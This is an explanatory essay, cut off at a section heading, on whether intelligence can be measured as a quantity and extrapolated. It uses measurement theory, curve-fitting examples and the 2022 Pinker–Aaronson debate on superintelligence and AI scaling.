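# Whether Intelligence Is a Quantity That Can Be Extrapolated

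## What makes something a quantity, and what extrapolation assumes

Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, and people ordinarily speak of having more or less of it. Most people can say that one acquaintance is cleverer than another. Forecasts about artificial intelligence often depend on whether we can also say how much cleverer, and whether that measure still applies beyond any intelligence yet seen. Many people who expect superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, expect it because they extend a line of past progress upward. Physicists extend measured laws in the same way and are frequently right. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in 2022 whether intelligence can be extrapolated like this, but the ideas needed to answer the question are older, starting with what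 numbers can represent.

### Scales, and which statements survive a change of units

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physical scientists and psychologists to decide whether human sensation could be measured. After seven years of debate, its 19 members had made little progress. One member argued that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add two sensations. Stevens, the psychologist whose loudness scale had been the committee's test case, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that measurement takes several forms. He distinguished them by how much one can change the numbers on a scale before they no longer serve their purpose.

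On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. The Mohs scale ranks ten minerals by which scratches which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Renumbering diamond as 50 would preserve the ranking, so the even spacing of the numbers doesn't show how much the minerals differ in hardness. A table in raschmeas.info's *hard headedness* (2014) compares the Mohs numbers with a different hardness measure, on which talc scores 1, gypsum 2, corundum 400 and diamond 1,500. Talc and gypsum are one Mohs step apart, as are corundum and diamond, but the gap on the other measure is 1 unit for the first pair and 1,100 for the second.

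An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, adds meaningful differences. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts 10, 20 and 30 °C to 50, 68 and 86 °F, and the two intervals are still equal to each other. Ratios are not meaningful on such a scale, because its zero is arbitrary. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. On the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero and which physicists reached only after long work on heat, the hotter object's temperature is about 10% higher.

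Length has a true zero, so it is measured on a ratio scale. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, whether we measure in metres or inches.

| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | A statement that survives | A statement that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Diamond is harder than corundum | Diamond exceeds corundum by as much as corundum exceeds topaz |
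| Interval | Celsius temperature | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | The morning warmed as much as the evening cooled | Noon was twice as hot as dawn |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive number | This plank is twice as long as that one | This plank's length is 2 (with no unit named) |

Suppose a test ranks four successive versions of an AI system, and its designers score them 1, 2, 4 and 8. Ability seems to double with each version. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress would look steady, and with 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, it would seem to be levelling off. All three sets of scores preserve the order. If the test can establish only order, there is no fact about which pattern of growth is correct, and we can extrapolate only that the next version will probably be better.

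On an interval scale, the difference between steady and accelerating progress is meaningful, but "doubling" still is not. One may add 100 to every score, which turns 1, 2, 4, 8 into 101, 102, 104, 108, or growth of a few per cent at most. Percentage growth and doubling times have meaning only on a ratio scale. Stevens thought logarithms were also proper only on ratio scales, a restriction that applies to the logarithmic charts on which steady doubling appears as a straight line.

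He also thought psychologists could usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, without defining zero intelligence. If he is right, "twice as intelligent" has no meaning yet. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) classifies measurements in AI research by the same types of scale. A model's leaderboard rank is ordinal. A capability score might reach an interval scale if researchers inferred it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a hidden trait from answers to many questions. Training time, energy use and the number of parameters (a model's adjustable internal numbers) are on ratio scales. The resources that go into an AI system can therefore be measured much more rigorously than its ability.

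In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that using Stevens's scheme to design statistical software ignores decades of work on data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores, though strictly improper, often leads to fruitful results. This seems a fair point about which calculations are worth trying, but it doesn't make ratios on an interval scale meaningful, so 60 °C is still not twice as hot as 30 °C.

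### What it takes to be a quantity

*Quantities and units*, a vocabulary from the international standards body ISO, uses "quantity" broadly enough to include "ordinal quantities" such as the Rockwell hardness of steel, though it notes that their differences and ratios have no physical meaning. The dispute about intelligence concerns a narrower sense, in which a quantity is an attribute, such as length or mass, that comes in amounts whose differences or ratios are meaningful.

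The psychologist Joel Michell has given the narrow sense an exact form. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, lists five conditions on the amounts of an attribute:

1. Any two amounts are either the same or differ by a third amount of the same attribute.
2. The order in which two amounts make up a larger one is irrelevant: a + b = b + a.
3. So is the grouping: a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c.
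4. Between any two different amounts there is another.
5. The series of amounts has no gaps: any set of them with an upper bound has a least upper bound.

The German mathematician Otto Hölder proved in 1901 that if amounts have this kind of structure, the ratio of any two is a positive real number. Measuring something then means finding its ratio to a chosen unit, and the number 5.3 in "5.3 metres" is something we discover about the world.

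The claim that an attribute meets the conditions for being a quantity is a hypothesis, and it may be false. For length, we can test parts of it directly by laying two rods end to end, swapping them, and seeing whether a third rod still spans the pair exactly. Michell complains that psychologists built instruments without first testing the hypothesis. He blames the definition of measurement they took from Stevens, the assigning of numerals to objects or events according to a rule, because any consistent scoring procedure satisfies it. Of 44 textbook definitions he found in one university's psychology library, 39 followed Stevens's pattern and none resembled the one used in physics.

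Nobody can lay two temperatures or two densities end to end, and the evidence that they are quantities is, as Michell stresses, entirely indirect. So being unable to lay two minds end to end doesn't show that intelligence isn't a quantity. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that, for attributes like these, one can build additive scales for two attributes at once by observing only their joint effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one varies the temperature and pressure of a gas and compares the resulting volumes. If the comparisons follow certain patterns, they fix additive scales for both temperature and pressure, even if the experimenter had no earlier way of measuring volume. Observations of order alone can therefore support more than an ordinal scale. To use this method for intelligence, somebody would have to look for such patterns and find them.

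The most familiar candidate for a single quantity of intelligence is the g factor, the statistical common factor in people's scores across different mental tests. It goes back to Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that performance on any intellectual task combines a general ability with an ability specific to that task. Michell notes that Spearman took both abilities to be quantities.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

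Interpolation is estimating a value between points already observed. Extrapolation is estimating values outside the range in which anyone has observed the relation, which is much riskier even when the arithmetic is identical.

Suppose an experimenter measures something at 0, 1 and 2 and gets 1, 2 and 4. The doubling curve 2^x and the quadratic 1 + x/2 + x²/2 both pass through all three points. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 100, 100/(1 + 99 × (49/99)^x), passes through the first two and misses the third by 1%, an error too small for many instruments to detect.

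| x | Doubling curve | Quadratic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (measured: 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (measured: 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| 2 (measured: 4) | 4 | 4 | 3.96 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7.69 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 92 |

At 1.5, between the measurements, the choice of curve hardly matters. At 10 the answers differ by a factor of 18, and the three measurements can't show which curve is right. More measurements between 0 and 2 would help only if they were precise enough to expose the small differences there. Knowledge from elsewhere about the process would settle the choice, for instance that whatever is growing has a limited food supply. The University of Waterloo course page *Extrapolation* sets the same condition. It says that error grows significantly outside the data, but that someone who knows the data are linear, quadratic or exponential may fit the best curve of that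 form. Extrapolating also requires assuming that the regime, the range of conditions within which the law holds to a stated accuracy, extends as far as the prediction.

One well-known extrapolation comes from athletics, where nobody doubts the measurements. Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004), in *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, fitted straight lines to a century of winning times in the Olympic 100 metres. The women's times were falling faster than the men's, and the lines, extended forward, crossed at the 2156 Games. The University of Southampton's *women tracking men* (2004) reported the predicted winning times for that year as 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men. The researchers said the crossing could come at any Games between 2064 and 2788. They also tried other curves, and *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a Calling Bullshit teaching case on the forecast, acknowledges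 that they could not reject the straight line as the best fit.

The lines put the women's winning time at 10.57 seconds in 2008, falling by about 0.017 seconds a year from there to 2156. At that rate the time would reach zero in about 2636, a century and a half before the end of the period that the researchers allowed for the crossing. A straight line can therefore be the best description of a hundred years of races and still be impossible as a law of running. The prediction also depends on which years are used to fit the line. The University of Texas' *Extrapolation Beyond the Range of the Data* points out that, for men's best times from 2001 to 2009, the trend up to 2006 would have predicted slower times for 2008 and 2009 than the runners achieved, while the trend from 2008 to 2009 would have predicted astonishingly fast times for 2013.

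AI researchers mostly extrapolate curves of a different shape, often power laws. In a power law, multiplying one variable by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For example, doubling the side of a square of any size quadruples its area. Loss is a measure of a model's prediction error, so lower is better. For language models, it is usually the error in predicting the next piece of text. A scaling law is a fitted relation, often a power law, between a model's loss and its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Scaling laws relate measured numbers, so one can ask, as with the sprint times, what keeps the trend going and how far it will continue. The fit cannot show whether a fall in loss amounts to a rise in intelligence.

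### Three claims that people run together

"Intelligence will keep growing exponentially" sounds like one prediction. It contains at least three claims:

1. Intelligence is one thing, so that minds have a single order from less to more.
2. Intelligence has a scale on which growth rates mean something.
3. The past trend will continue.

A single ordering, a scale that supports percentages and a lasting trend do not always occur together. Minerals can be ranked by scratch hardness, but their Mohs numbers don't show what percentage harder one is than another. Sprint times are on a ratio scale, where percentages are meaningful, but their trend cannot continue for ever. A steady trend also doesn't require a single underlying thing. A price index combines bread, rent and train fares, and it may still rise by 2% a year for decades.

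The claim that intelligence is one thing can fail because the ranking of two systems can depend on how their skills are weighted. Suppose one AI system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in writing, and another scores 60 and 80. On a plain average, the second system wins by 70 to 65. If mathematics counts double, the first wins by about 73 to 67. Unless something other than taste fixes the weights, neither system is more capable than the other, and for this reason Perrier warns that a single scale of AI capability might not exist. Two systems could still be ranked if one scored higher than the other at everything.

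Each claim needs different evidence. Whether intelligence is one thing depends on how far different abilities rise and fall together, and whether it has the right kind of scale depends on the results of tests like those Michell asks for. Judging whether a trend will last requires knowing what has produced it. Evidence that intelligence is many things therefore does not show that progress will stop. Even when a trend has held for ten years, the forecaster may not know what aspect of intelligence, if any, it measures.

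Three positions divide the field. Critics hold that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each suited to certain problems, and that "much more of it" therefore has no clear meaning. Some defenders of superintelligence argue without using a scale that a system could be clearly superhuman, whether or not anyone can measure by how much. Others argue that measured trends such as scaling laws are regular enough to extrapolate.

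## The critics' case: intelligence is a set of mechanisms, not an amount

Pinker holds that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, and that people who worry about a machine with far more intelligence have not said what the machine would have more of. He debated Aaronson on Aaronson's blog in 2022, when researchers were arguing over how far companies could get by enlarging language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), published in June, includes an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's reply and Pinker's answer. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, published a month later, includes a second essay by Pinker.

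### Pinker's argument

Pinker criticizes the idea of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the hoped-for system that could do any intellectual work. He finds most descriptions of it either circular ("smarter than humans in every way") or mystical. In his June essay, he suggests that intelligence, defined by how it works, is "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Using information means computing in ways that follow the laws of the world, such as logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularity. Attaining a goal usually means balancing several conflicting goals.

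On this definition, a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. A basketball strategy may be clever for a team that wants to win but stupid for one that wants to lose, or clever under professional rules but stupid under college rules. Goals are neither intelligent nor stupid in themselves, and no physical system can know every law of the world it inhabits. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

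He had made the same case in his book *Enlightenment Now*, an extract of which appeared in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", software modules that each hold knowledge of how to pursue some goal in some domain. People are equipped to find food, charm mates and bring up children, while computers can do things people can't, such as simulate the climate. These problems require different knowledge, and a real system has to acquire it by engaging with the world one domain at a time.

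The argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. Which behaviour is intelligent depends on the goal and the environment.
3. A system attains its goals through particular mechanisms, and no mechanism works for every goal in every environment.
4. So intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each suited to certain problems.
5. We can project an attribute beyond the range we have seen only if it comes in amounts that still mean the same thing there.
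6. A collection of mechanisms has no such amount.
7. So "much more intelligence" has no clear meaning, and nobody can project it.

Pinker more or less states the first four steps. The fifth and sixth are additions that he needs to get from those four to his complaint that people treat intelligence as a "wonder stuff" that one can have in different amounts.

Andrew Gauthier, commenting on the June post, objected that Pinker confuses a strategy with the system that produces it. The same basketball player can work out strategies for both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and translate a sentence. This seems right. The basketball example shows that a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal, but it doesn't show that this is true of players. Pinker needs evidence about minds to say that a player's mind is a bundle of gadgets.

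In a comment reprinted in *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (Benzon, 2022), another reader, Alex, accepted Pinker's definition but pointed out that it gives no way to rank intelligences. Even if a player copes with many environments, the definition includes no rule for weighing success in one against failure in another. Alex suggested breaking intelligence into parts such as clock speed, memory and algorithmic efficiency.

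### The analogies: horsepower, ratings and superpowers

Pinker has defended the g factor as a real feature of human test scores, so Sarah Constantin asked him why g should not still make sense somewhat beyond the highest human scores. Pinker answered that g is useful for studying differences between people but irrelevant to AI. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania suggests that poor objections to g may have primed its defenders to imagine a linear scale running across species and on to machines.

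Pinker compares g to horsepower, which is a meaningful variable but doesn't explain how cars move. He means that g summarises many contributors to the brain's efficiency, and that an engineer who knows only the number doesn't know what to build. But the comparison is a poor argument against treating intelligence as an amount, because horsepower is on a ratio scale. A 200-horsepower engine delivers energy at twice the rate of a 100-horsepower engine, whether it runs on petrol or steam, and a forecaster could sensibly project the horsepower of next year's cars.

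Pinker's other comparisons, from the July essay, suit his purpose better. A consumer magazine may give each car an overall rating, and a pentathlon produces an overall score. Such totals are informative because their parts tend to go together. A car with a powerful engine often has good suspension and a good sound system, and better swimmers are on average better fencers and shooters. But we can't learn from the total how engines or bodies work, or what a car with ten times the highest rating would be like. Pinker calls the extrapolation to a "supervehicle" or "superathlete" an exercise in fantasy.

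The comparison also suggests how an overall score could fail outside the range of cases it was based on. Someone who remembers long strings of digits tends to have a large vocabulary, but a machine can have one ability without the other. A few lines of code recall digits far better than any human. Old-fashioned AI programs could beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary tests, analogies and puzzles about sequences of shapes, but none of them could drive a car. If superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, Pinker says, it would have been here since the 1970s. A reader called Ilay made a similar point about physical strength. A single strength score would be useful for comparing most people, but it would mean little for comparing a person with a cow and nothing for comparing a person with a jackhammer.

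Aaronson thought the record of language models supported the opposite view. They had mastered arithmetic first, then multi-step word problems up to high-school level, but still failed at elite competitions, and human pupils progress in the same order. He asked why that would happen unless the models had started with a little general mathematical ability and were gaining more. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied that the order was different. GPT-3 did much worse on short sums with two operations, such as (1 + 7) × 3, than on a single operation with four-digit numbers. A program that found integrals of very complicated expressions worked only if the variable was x and the numbers were small, and it couldn't handle definite integrals, which students meet soon after the basic kind. Davis's cases date from 2022 and before, so they don't show what later systems can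 do. But placing the systems he described on a single human scale of mathematical ability would have led to wrong guesses about their other skills.

Uneven ability is a problem for the critics too. Critics who deny that there is one scale of intelligence can't use a machine's silliest mistake to place it low on that scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which also rejects a single linear quantity, concludes that an excellent IQ-test result doesn't warrant assumptions about broad abilities, but that failure at a seemingly obvious task doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

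Pinker's last comparison is with superpowers. Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and near-invulnerability, and would recognise Superman on meeting him, but that doesn't mean some advanced physiology produces all those feats. Steroids make people faster and stronger, but no dose would produce Superman. We do have machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and the word "superpower" would not help anyone understand them. Pinker thinks superintelligence is likewise a list of imagined feats, with no single thing that produces them. He repeated this after ChatGPT's release, in remarks that *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI Feb 2023* (2023) quotes, calling AGI incoherent in the same way as a "general machine".

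Aaronson complained that "incoherent" was the wrong word. He calls a concept coherent if we could recognise an instance of it, so a perpetual-motion machine is coherent but physically impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. Since Pinker admits that we'd recognise a superintelligence, Aaronson said, he must mean that it can't exist, which is a claim about the world. Pinker answered that he meant that the word "superintelligence" corresponds to no single actual phenomenon. That claim is still partly about the world, because people have to investigate to find out whether a list of feats has one cause.

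### Counting infections, and the contrast with physics

In his reply to Pinker's first essay, Aaronson compared attitudes to AI with attitudes to Covid. In February 2020 many serious people dismissed the simple extrapolation of case numbers because its conclusion seemed absurd, but by March they had accepted it. Pinker objected to the analogy between an exponential increase in infected people and an "exponential increase in intelligence in AI systems".

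Nobody has defined a unit or a zero point for intelligence, so "doubling" it has no meaning yet. In an epidemic, the unit is one infected person and zero means that nobody is infected, so going from 500 cases to 1,000 is a doubling. We also know that cases double because each infected person infects others, so new cases rise in proportion to existing ones until too few people are left to infect.

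Pinker is right about this, but Aaronson argued that a conclusion can seem absurd and still follow from the trend, not that intelligence doubles as infections do. His argument could apply to the number of tasks AI systems perform or the money people spend on those systems, both of which we can count.

Davis went further than Pinker in a comment under the same post. He called it an error, "and not an innocuous one", to think that intelligence is a well-defined scalar (a quantity that a single number can express) which people of exceptional achievement have in the highest degree. He wrote that there is very little reason to think that what made Jane Austen exceptional had anything in common with what made the mathematician Ramanujan so.

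Neither of Pinker's essays compares intelligence with physics, where extrapolation often succeeds. One can, however, reconstruct such an argument from what he says about infections and what Davis says about scalars:

1. A physicist who carries a law beyond the data projects a quantity, such as mass, whose amounts mean the same thing inside and outside the measured range.
2. The physicist also knows something about what produces the relation, and so has a reason to expect it to continue.
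3. A score for intelligence sums up a mixture of mechanisms, and the mixture changes from one system to the next.
4. Nobody has an account of what makes such a score rise that would say how far it will go on rising.
5. So the success of extrapolation in physics is no reason to trust the extrapolation of intelligence.

This reconstructed argument reaches a weaker conclusion than Pinker's. It removes a precedent for extrapolation but doesn't rule out AI systems becoming much better at everything people do. It also doesn't apply to quantities that researchers can measure directly, such as a language model's loss. A defender of extrapolation would most likely attack the fourth premise by offering an explanation of why AI systems improve as they grow.

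### Many dimensions and many situations

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, argued in his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He wrote that each species combines many kinds of thinking in its own proportions, and that a squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human can do.

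If intelligence has several dimensions, as Kelly argues, that would rule out a single overall ranking. But to show that "more" has no meaning at all, he would also have to show that the separate dimensions aren't quantities. We can't say whether a long thin box is bigger than a short wide one until we choose between length and volume, but each side still has a length, and if the boxes were growing we could project every side.

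François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in the same year that intelligence is situational, depending on a mind's body, surroundings and culture as well as its brain. He was writing against the intelligence explosion, the prediction that an AI able to design better AIs would quickly leave humans far behind. His argument relied on the "no free lunch" theorem. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes him as writing that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that an intelligence can be understood only in relation to a particular problem. Human intelligence is specialised for being human, he argued, and he doubted that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body. He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's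 conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. He added that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the reply for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He pointed out that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, most of which have no pattern, whereas our world does have patterns. If all sequences of coin flips were equally likely, a head and a tail would still be equally likely after a thousand heads in a row, and no method of learning from experience could help predict the next flip.

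Now suppose instead that a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, and that every value of this chance is equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails this is 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails it is about 2/3. Yudkowsky compares the rule with other ways of predicting:

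- A program that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is the best possible if the coin happens to have that bias, and bad otherwise.
- Laplace's rule does almost as well on the same coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn a bias of 0.07.
- A person can notice that HTTHTTHTT repeats, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a probability of 1/3 for heads.
- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer can carry out, would learn any sequence that a short program can generate.

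Each of these methods handles a wider range of patterns than the one before it, so "more general" does mean something. Yudkowsky thinks humans are more general than octopuses in the same way, since humans have walked on the Moon. He also asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees, who depend on their surroundings just as much. On the limits of the cleverest people, he cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go from scratch by playing against itself and far surpassed human players in three days.

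Yudkowsky seems to be right about the theorem. Aaronson agrees, and says that in 25 years in computer science he has heard people invoke it at least 50 times and has never found that it shed light on the subject. But Yudkowsky only ranks the fixed guess, Laplace's rule and a person in order, and he calls the ranking informal. It doesn't show whether the step from Laplace's rule to a person is larger than the step from the fixed guess to Laplace's rule. The ranking therefore answers Chollet's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence, but it doesn't provide a growth rate to project.

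Go may also be a special case. Benzon observes that a few simple rules generate every possible position in chess, so programmers can apply more computing power to it quite directly, and he puts Go in the same class. Images and language have no such closed set of possibilities. Yudkowsky had already said he saw no sharp break between Go and the wider problems that people solve, and he challenged his opponents to identify one. Benzon's distinction could be one, but it shows only that some problems are harder to tackle with computing power.

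Chollet later moved towards measurement. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after 1,000 rounds and the other after a million, they are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is much more intelligent. Because efficiency comes in degrees, this definition treats intelligence as an amount. But the amount depends on the chosen range of tasks, and choosing another range could reverse the ranking.

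### Do many mechanisms rule out an amount?

Pinker's conclusion depends on assuming that if intelligence consists of many mechanisms, it has no amount. That does not hold in general. A computer consists of many parts, including processors, memory and storage, yet it has a measurable speed.

A computer's speed depends on the task. For example, one computer might edit a video in 10 minutes and search a database in 40, while another takes 20 minutes for each.

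| Work to do | Computer A | Computer B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 10 min | 20 min | A |
| One search | 40 min | 20 min | B |
| One video and one search | 50 min | 40 min | B |
| Three videos and one search | 70 min | 80 min | A |

For any stated mixture of work, the times are on a ratio scale. With one video and one search, B is 1.25 times as fast as A, and if B's successors kept improving at that mixture, one could draw the trend and try to extend it. But every speed depends on the mixture. If intelligence is like this, the critics are right that there is no single amount of it, but wrong to infer that there is nothing to project. They would also need the premise that no common unit exists for comparing the results of the many mechanisms. Nobody has yet found a unit that covers all of intelligence, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since physicists also once lacked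 a proper scale of temperature.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, share Pinker's conclusion but reject his argument for it. They argue that changing a mechanism's parts, or how they work together, makes it a different mechanism. But two people with very different brains can be equally intelligent, and a human and an animal can be equally intelligent on a given task, so intelligence can't be the mechanism. Barack and Jaegle treat it instead as a disposition, a standing tendency to perform a task successfully in the right conditions, which belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare it to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb only when all three parts are present. They hold that agents can't be compared on a common scale because their contexts differ. But they also say that performance of a task ranges from dismal to the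 best possible, so they accept degrees of intelligence within a task, just as the computer's speed could be measured within a task.

Aaronson found a sharper counterexample in the computer. Because it can follow any program, one machine can be used to talk to friends, play music, read books, keep a calendar, write documents, order food and do difficult calculations. A 19th-century sceptic who heard only this list of uses could reasonably have made Pinker's argument about Superman, and asked why anyone would expect one "superpower" to provide such different abilities.

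In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, which Walker published, the physicist David Deutsch made a related point about washing machines. Half a century ago, they had custom electronics that could only run a washing machine. They now contain general-purpose chips, because programming one is cheaper than designing a special circuit. Pinker replied that a washing machine's chip would be a poor choice for playing video games. Deutsch granted that some hardware will stay specialised, and also said that a universal computer comes with almost none of the knowledge its tasks require. The example shows that one mechanism can serve very different ends, but not that the mechanism has an amount of intelligence.

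Pinker's best answer to the 19th-century sceptic was already in the messages Aaronson was replying to. In the 1960s people prophesied nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which we still don't have and almost certainly never will. They are physically possible, but they would be very hard to build and of doubtful benefit. Such failures may be as common as successes like the computer, and imagination alone can't tell them apart. One has to look at the constraints, costs and benefits. Pinker thinks these count against a machine that surpasses people at everything, since even driving had proved unexpectedly hard to automate and nobody has an obvious reason to duplicate a whole human being.

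Aaronson replied that most of this is a matter of timescale. The sceptic's warning about difficulty would have been right as advice to engineers starting a century's work, but wrong as an argument that the finished computer made no sense. The vacuum cleaner comparison also weakens Pinker's case somewhat, because everyone understands what a nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner would be, and its suction could be measured. If superintelligence resembles it, the word has a clear enough meaning, and Pinker's case depends on evidence about engineering and demand.

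## The reply that superhuman intelligence makes sense without a scale

Aaronson admits he has no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone superintelligence. In his June 2022 reply to Pinker, he instead describes a machine that he thinks nearly anyone would call superintelligent. His description doesn't mention an amount of intelligence.

### A sped-up Einstein

Aaronson's argument has five steps:

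1. Thinking is a kind of computation. A computer could therefore say whatever Albert Einstein would have said, if only by simulating his brain neuron by neuron.
2. If a computer can run this simulation, a better one can run it a thousand times faster.
3. Engineers could do the same with other minds, such as the mathematician John von Neumann, Ramanujan and Jane Austen, and let thousands of copies talk to each other.
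4. These minds would soon outdo all human thinkers. People would have little intellectual work left except to understand the machines' ideas and carry them out.
5. Such minds would plainly be superintelligent, so whether anyone can achieve superintelligence is "merely" an engineering question.

Aaronson expects that the simulation, starting with the physics Einstein knew in 1904, would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Einstein took about ten years to get from one to the other, and a thousandth of ten years is under four days. In a year the simulation would have a thousand years of thinking time, with Einstein always at his peak.

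The "thousand" in this argument is a ratio of speeds and "thousands of copies" is a count, so both are numbers on ratio scales. The fourth step requires only an ordering, in which the machines do better than people at intellectual work, but not by any stated amount. So Aaronson can agree with Pinker that intelligence has no unit and still keep his conclusion.

Deutsch argues for the first step in the dialogue that Walker published. He says that a universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can perform. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does. Pinker granted that this was possible in theory, given an arbitrary amount of time and computing power. His condition matters for the second step, because a computer that took a century to simulate one second of Einstein's thought would still be universal. Running the simulation quickly requires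 a further assumption about hardware.

Aaronson doesn't expect engineers to build AI by copying brains, and nobody knows the detailed structure of Einstein's. Aaronson also accepts that someone could agree with his whole argument and still think that superintelligence is thousands of years away, or that AI has covered only 0.00001% of the distance so far. Pinker's complaint that current AI doesn't think as Einstein did, by picturing physical scenes and manipulating equations, is therefore about how to build superintelligence, not whether the idea makes sense.

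### Whether more speed means more genius

Pinker also objected that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He said Einstein was weak on quantum physics and announced in the early 1950s that only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell's plan for peace was to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to world government. A simulated Russell could repeat that plan in nanoseconds, but Pinker doubted that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for giving such advice faster.

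Mateus Araújo, a reader of the blog, thought this unfairly changed the standard, because he would be satisfied with a machine that discovered relativity in a couple of hours. But one very fast physicist would outdo people only in physics, so Aaronson needs the other minds in his third step.

Davis imagined a mediocre scientist in 1910 who stubbornly rejected special relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Sped up a thousandfold, this man would presumably write thousands of mediocre papers and make no great breakthrough. Yet Einstein wasn't a thousand times more intelligent than him, and might not even have had a higher IQ. Davis concluded that genius has little to do with speed. He accepted that a sped-up Einstein might have written the great papers of 1905 in a day and finished general relativity within a week, but he didn't think anyone could be confident that Einstein would have achieved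 much more after that.

The example of the mediocre scientist shows that speed doesn't turn a poor thinker into a good one. But Aaronson's argument starts with Einstein, who was already a good thinker, so the example weakens it only if Einstein had nearly run out of ideas. Aaronson called it a "radical, non-obvious position" to hold that Einstein at his peak, given a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, would have produced little more than he did.

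*Einstein-Years*, a post by the physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons, offers some evidence for that position by looking at the 76 years Einstein actually lived. After his great discoveries, Einstein spent decades on a unified theory of physics and, as far as the blogger knows, made no useful progress. The blogger attributes this to Einstein's fit with the problems rather than to his age. Einstein had the right background, temperament and interests for certain problems, but eventually the problems that interested him were no longer ones he could solve. The blogger suspects that any genius given a thousand years would eventually stop making discoveries.

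But the blogger thinks Aaronson's argument works again if the machine simulates a population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over time. A century of physicists found the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, which Einstein would not have found in a century of work. This machine would be harder to build, because it would also have to simulate whatever produces new scientists with new interests. Thousands of copies of Einstein would all have his background and might all get stuck on the same unified theory.

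Aaronson fixed the argument the same way in his reply to Davis, saying that he had never meant to rely on a lone genius. He asked Davis to imagine a community of great thinkers producing a prize-worthy novel at one click and a publishable computer science paper at the next. He then asked whether Davis thought this was impossible, possible but never going to happen, or likely to happen but not "superintelligence". If Davis meant the last, Aaronson said, they were only arguing about a word.

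Davis answered that a great novel comes from a lifetime of experience. Running Jane Austen a thousand times faster in 1813 might have produced *Pride and Prejudice* in minutes, but he saw no reason to think it would then have produced *Emma*, let alone *War and Peace*. He added that in a film of all human history played at a thousand times the speed, everything would happen a thousand times faster, but he did not see why that would matter.

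The film is a poor comparison because it speeds everyone up equally, while in Aaronson's story only the machines speed up. Davis makes a better point about experience, which is that a simulated novelist would need a simulated life to write about. A reader called "dubious" suspected that Einstein too might need a whole simulated world to stimulate him. These requirements would make the project larger, but it would still be meaningful. Aaronson asked Davis to suppose that the simulated Austen did write a thousand new novels, and that literary scholars who had never read any Austen judged them as good as the real ones. Someone who says this can't happen is making a prediction about machines, and understands well enough what it would mean for them to succeed.

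### Searching for theories and waiting for experiments

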